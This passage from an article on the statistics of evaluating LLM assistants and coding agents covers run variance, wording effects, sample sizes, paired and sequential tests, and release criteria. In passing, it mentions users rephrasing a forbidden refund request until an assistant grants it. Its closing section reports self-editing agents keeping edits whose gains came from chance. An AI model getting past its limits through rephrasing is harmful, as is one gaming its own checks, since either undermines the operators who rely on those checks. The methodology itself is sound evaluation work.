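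Scores over many tasks also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and failed, but searched a whole folder in the other and solved the issue.

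Scores for short answers can vary much less between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), they varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 points over five runs. A coding agent takes many steps, so a small early difference has more chances to grow. Jarmak therefore advises teams to measure the spread on their own tasks before they treat a gain of 2 or 3 points as an improvement.

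### Separating wording from chance

Developers can separate the effect of wording from chance by running each wording several times. If R is the number of runs per wording, then

wording variance ≈ variance of the wordings' pass rates − run variance / R.

The last term is the variance among the pass rates expected from chance alone. If four wordings of a question pass 9, 8, 3 and 2 times out of ten, their pass rates have a variance of 0.123. The variance between runs of the same wording averages 0.172. Dividing that by the ten runs gives about 0.017 from chance, and the remaining 0.106 comes from the wording. If the counts were 5, 6, 4 and 5, the pass rates would have a variance of 0.007, which is less than the 0.027 expected from chance, so there would be no sign of a wording effect.

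*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* could separate variation within a model from variation between prompts because it collected 100 outputs for every pair of model and prompt.

### Why extra runs can't replace extra tasks or wordings

The overall score also depends on which tasks and wordings the developers happened to choose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, adds up these sources of error. In a simplified form, for one model at one temperature, the squared standard error of the score is

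T/N + W/V + I/P + C/M.

- T is the variance in difficulty between tasks, and N is the number of tasks.
- W is the variance between the average scores of different wordings, and V is the number of wordings.
- I is the variance that arises because a wording helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and P is the number of different task–wording pairs.
- C is the chance variance between identical runs, and M is the total number of runs.

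Repeating the same prompts raises only M, so it shrinks only the last term. The table compares four ways to allocate 2,000 runs, using the invented values T = 0.10, W = 0.0004, I = 0.04 and C = 0.07.

| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 wording, 10 runs of each | 3.4 |
| 200 tasks, 10 wordings, 1 run of each | 2.4 |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 wording, 1 run of each | 2.2 |
| 2,000 tasks divided among 10 wordings, 1 run of each | 1.2 |

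Running 200 tasks once each in one wording would give a standard error of 3.8 points, so the first design uses ten times as many runs to reduce the standard error only slightly.

Messing found the same pattern on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Running each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that added new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out. At large budgets, that design also had about half the error of running every question once in one wording.

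The four wordings in this test scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, so wording was a minor source of error. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which led to many cut-off answers because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Including it and marking those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Some of this error cancels out in a comparison. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes wordings that shift all scores from wordings that change their ranking. If the shop tests its old and new versions with the same wordings, a shift that affects both equally doesn't change the difference between their scores. The shift still matters if the shop wants to know whether the assistant reaches a fixed standard, such as 90%.

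### Detecting a fall from 70% to 67%

Suppose the current assistant decides 70% of a set of difficult refund cases correctly, and the developers want to notice if a new system prompt lowers this to 67%. Anthropic eventually found a drop of roughly this size in Claude Code. The developers first choose the test's significance level and power. At a 5% significance level, 5% of tests raise a false alarm when the new prompt makes no difference. With 80% power, the test detects a real drop of this size 80% of the time.

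If each version gets its own independent tasks, the number of tasks per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

- p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates, 0.70 and 0.67. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), so the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2211 = 0.4311.
- δ is the difference to detect, 0.03.
- z₁ is 1.96, the number of standard errors that an observed difference must exceed to count as significant at the 5% level.
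- z₂ is 0.84, the extra distance that a real difference needs in order to clear that bar 80% of the time.

This gives 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 tasks per version. *AgentAssay* prints a version of the formula for detecting only a fall, which gives about 2,960 tasks. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

#### Running the same tasks on both versions

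The developers can save most of this work by giving both versions the same tasks. Score each task −1 if it passed before and fails now, +1 if it failed before and passes now, and 0 if the verdict is unchanged. If q is the share of tasks whose verdict changes, the variance of these scores is q − δ², which is almost exactly q. The number of pairs is then

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × q / δ².

With q = 0.10, this is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870. A fall of 3 points then means 6.5% of tasks got worse and 3.5% got better. Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so its difficulty cancels out.

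The assumed 10% may be too low. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three GPT models on 900 questions. Between single runs of an older and a newer model, 14.7% of verdicts changed, which would raise the requirement to about 1,280 pairs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and gives a rule of thumb that q is near p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 70%, q would be 0.21 and the shop would need about 1,830 pairs. A small prompt edit may change fewer verdicts than a new model, but some verdicts change by chance even without an edit. The shop can measure how many by running the old version twice.

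Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than they do for a single score. Wang found that in paired comparisons, chance variation between runs is usually larger than the variation between tasks. If chance accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 variance, running each task four times on each version cuts that part to 0.02 and the total to 0.04, so about 350 tasks are enough instead of 870. That takes 1,400 runs per version instead of 870, which is worthwhile if someone has to work out the right decision for each task by hand.

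Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that agents with a typical spread need about 9 runs each on the 500 issues to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures treat the 500 issues as fixed, so a developer can use them to plan a test of whether an agent is better on those issues, but not whether it would be better on others.

### Related tasks, many comparisons and missed effects

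All these formulas assume that tasks are independent. If ten refund cases depend on the same paragraph of the returns page, a version that misreads it may fail all ten, so the ten cases give little more information than one. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the shop needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the shop needs about 2,440 pairs instead of 870.

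Yu and colleagues studied how surrounding code affects security, using 145 tasks from 51 projects. Six of those projects supplied 67 of the tasks, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole projects rather than single tasks.

They also planned 18 comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, 18 tests at the 5% level would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Yu and colleagues used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

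The study's threshold for a difference that matters in practice, chosen beforehand, was 3 points, but the study had 80% power only for differences of at least 5.6 points. The 3.7-point gain in secure code from Claude Code's selection had a corrected p-value of 0.19. The study would probably have missed a real gain of that size, so this result isn't evidence that the selection had no effect. The 5.5-point gain from tracing untrusted input had a corrected p-value of 0.006.

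The shop therefore shouldn't release a version just because a test found no significant fall. It can decide how large a fall it would tolerate, say 3 points, and require the whole 95% interval for the change to lie above −3. If 10% of verdicts change but the average doesn't, 870 pairs give an interval from −2.1 to +2.1 points, and the version passes. With 200 pairs the interval runs from −4.4 to +4.4, so a fall of 4 points is still plausible and the version doesn't pass, although neither test found a significant difference.

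Automatic release checks can also be triggered by differences too small to mean anything. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a check that used 60 samples per dataset and rejected a version whose scores shifted by 0.01 and 0.02, or about one case in 60. The rejection was right because the developers had made that version worse on purpose, but a harmless version could easily differ by one case.

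### Which score should decide a release

The average is only one possible criterion. The table gives invented results for three versions of the shop's assistant. Each version is tested on the same cases, with several wordings of each case and several runs of each wording.

| Version | Average | Worst wording | Cases passed on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| B | 88% | 86% | 62% |
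| C | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Version A makes the most correct decisions overall. Version B is the safest if users can rephrase a request, such as one for a forbidden refund, until it works. Version C handles the most cases correctly every time, which matters if nobody reviews its decisions. It also has more cases that it nearly always gets wrong, but the shop can identify those and pass them to a person.

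The gap between the first and last columns can be wide for real agents. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average run, but only 15.5% in all five runs. Devstral-2, a stronger model, solved 63.5% on an average run and 49.1% in all five. The criterion has to include the number of runs, because a case that passes 95% of the time will pass five runs in a row 77% of the time, but twenty in a row only 36%.

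If ten wordings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score will be about 3 points too low on average. Developers should therefore rerun the worst wording before trusting its score. For the same reason, if a developer tries ten system prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average.

None of these columns shows which cases got worse. Xu and Wu ran each of their 900 questions 50 times on each model, and counted a change as reliable if the pass rate moved by at least 20 points and a corrected significance test confirmed it. In the six comparisons where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. They chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

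Single runs were a poor guide to these regressions. Across all the comparisons, 202 results got reliably worse, but one run of each model showed a change from pass to fail in only 87 of them. The single runs also showed 88 other changes from pass to fail, including eight on questions where the newer model was reliably better. A developer who reads the newly failing cases after one run will miss many real regressions and waste time on false ones. Fifty runs per case would be expensive for the shop's whole test set, but not for the few dozen cases where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

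### Getting by with fewer runs

A small pilot can show where extra runs would reduce the standard error most. Messing ran one for a safety benchmark in which models judge the answers. A design with three wordings and three judges, with one run of each combination, needed nine times as many runs as a single wording and judge and cut the standard error by 49%. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight runs of each combination needed 120 times as many runs and reduced the error by only another 5%.

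Another approach is to choose each run based on the results so far. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) concentrates runs on the prompts whose reliability is still unclear. On three benchmarks, its method tried every prompt at least once within twice as many runs as there were prompts. On a fourth, JailbreakBench, this took four times as many runs as prompts, and estimates from few runs depended heavily on the starting assumptions.

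*AgentAssay* uses a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a case still passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. After each run, the test adds log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 to a total for a pass, or log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for a failure. It accepts the version if the total falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the total rises to 2.89. With these limits, the test wrongly rejects about 5% of versions that still pass at 90% and wrongly accepts about 10% of those that have fallen to 80%. It can accept a version after 20 runs if all of them pass, or reject it after five if all of them fail. On average it takes about 54 runs at either pass rate, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates.

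In *AgentAssay*'s experiment, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But every run passed, so the test stopped about as early as it could, and there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. The tool also compares patterns in how an agent works, such as how many steps it takes. This comparison detected 86% of changes in behaviour according to one table and 79% according to a figure, though a change in behaviour may be harmless.

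Developers can't get the same saving by repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping once p drops below 0.05. If they check ten times at equal intervals, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) calls a test "anytime valid" if its false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when the developers stop.

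*PACE* (2026) uses such a test for agents that edit themselves, since each edit they try is another chance to mistake a lucky score for a real improvement. When the agent kept any edit that seemed to raise its score, 33% to 53% of the accepted edits were false improvements. With the anytime-valid test, none were, and the agent still accepted the one real improvement at every setting tried. In another experiment, with a small Qwen model, the simpler rule accepted about 15 edits, and the model's accuracy on held-out questions fell below its starting level.
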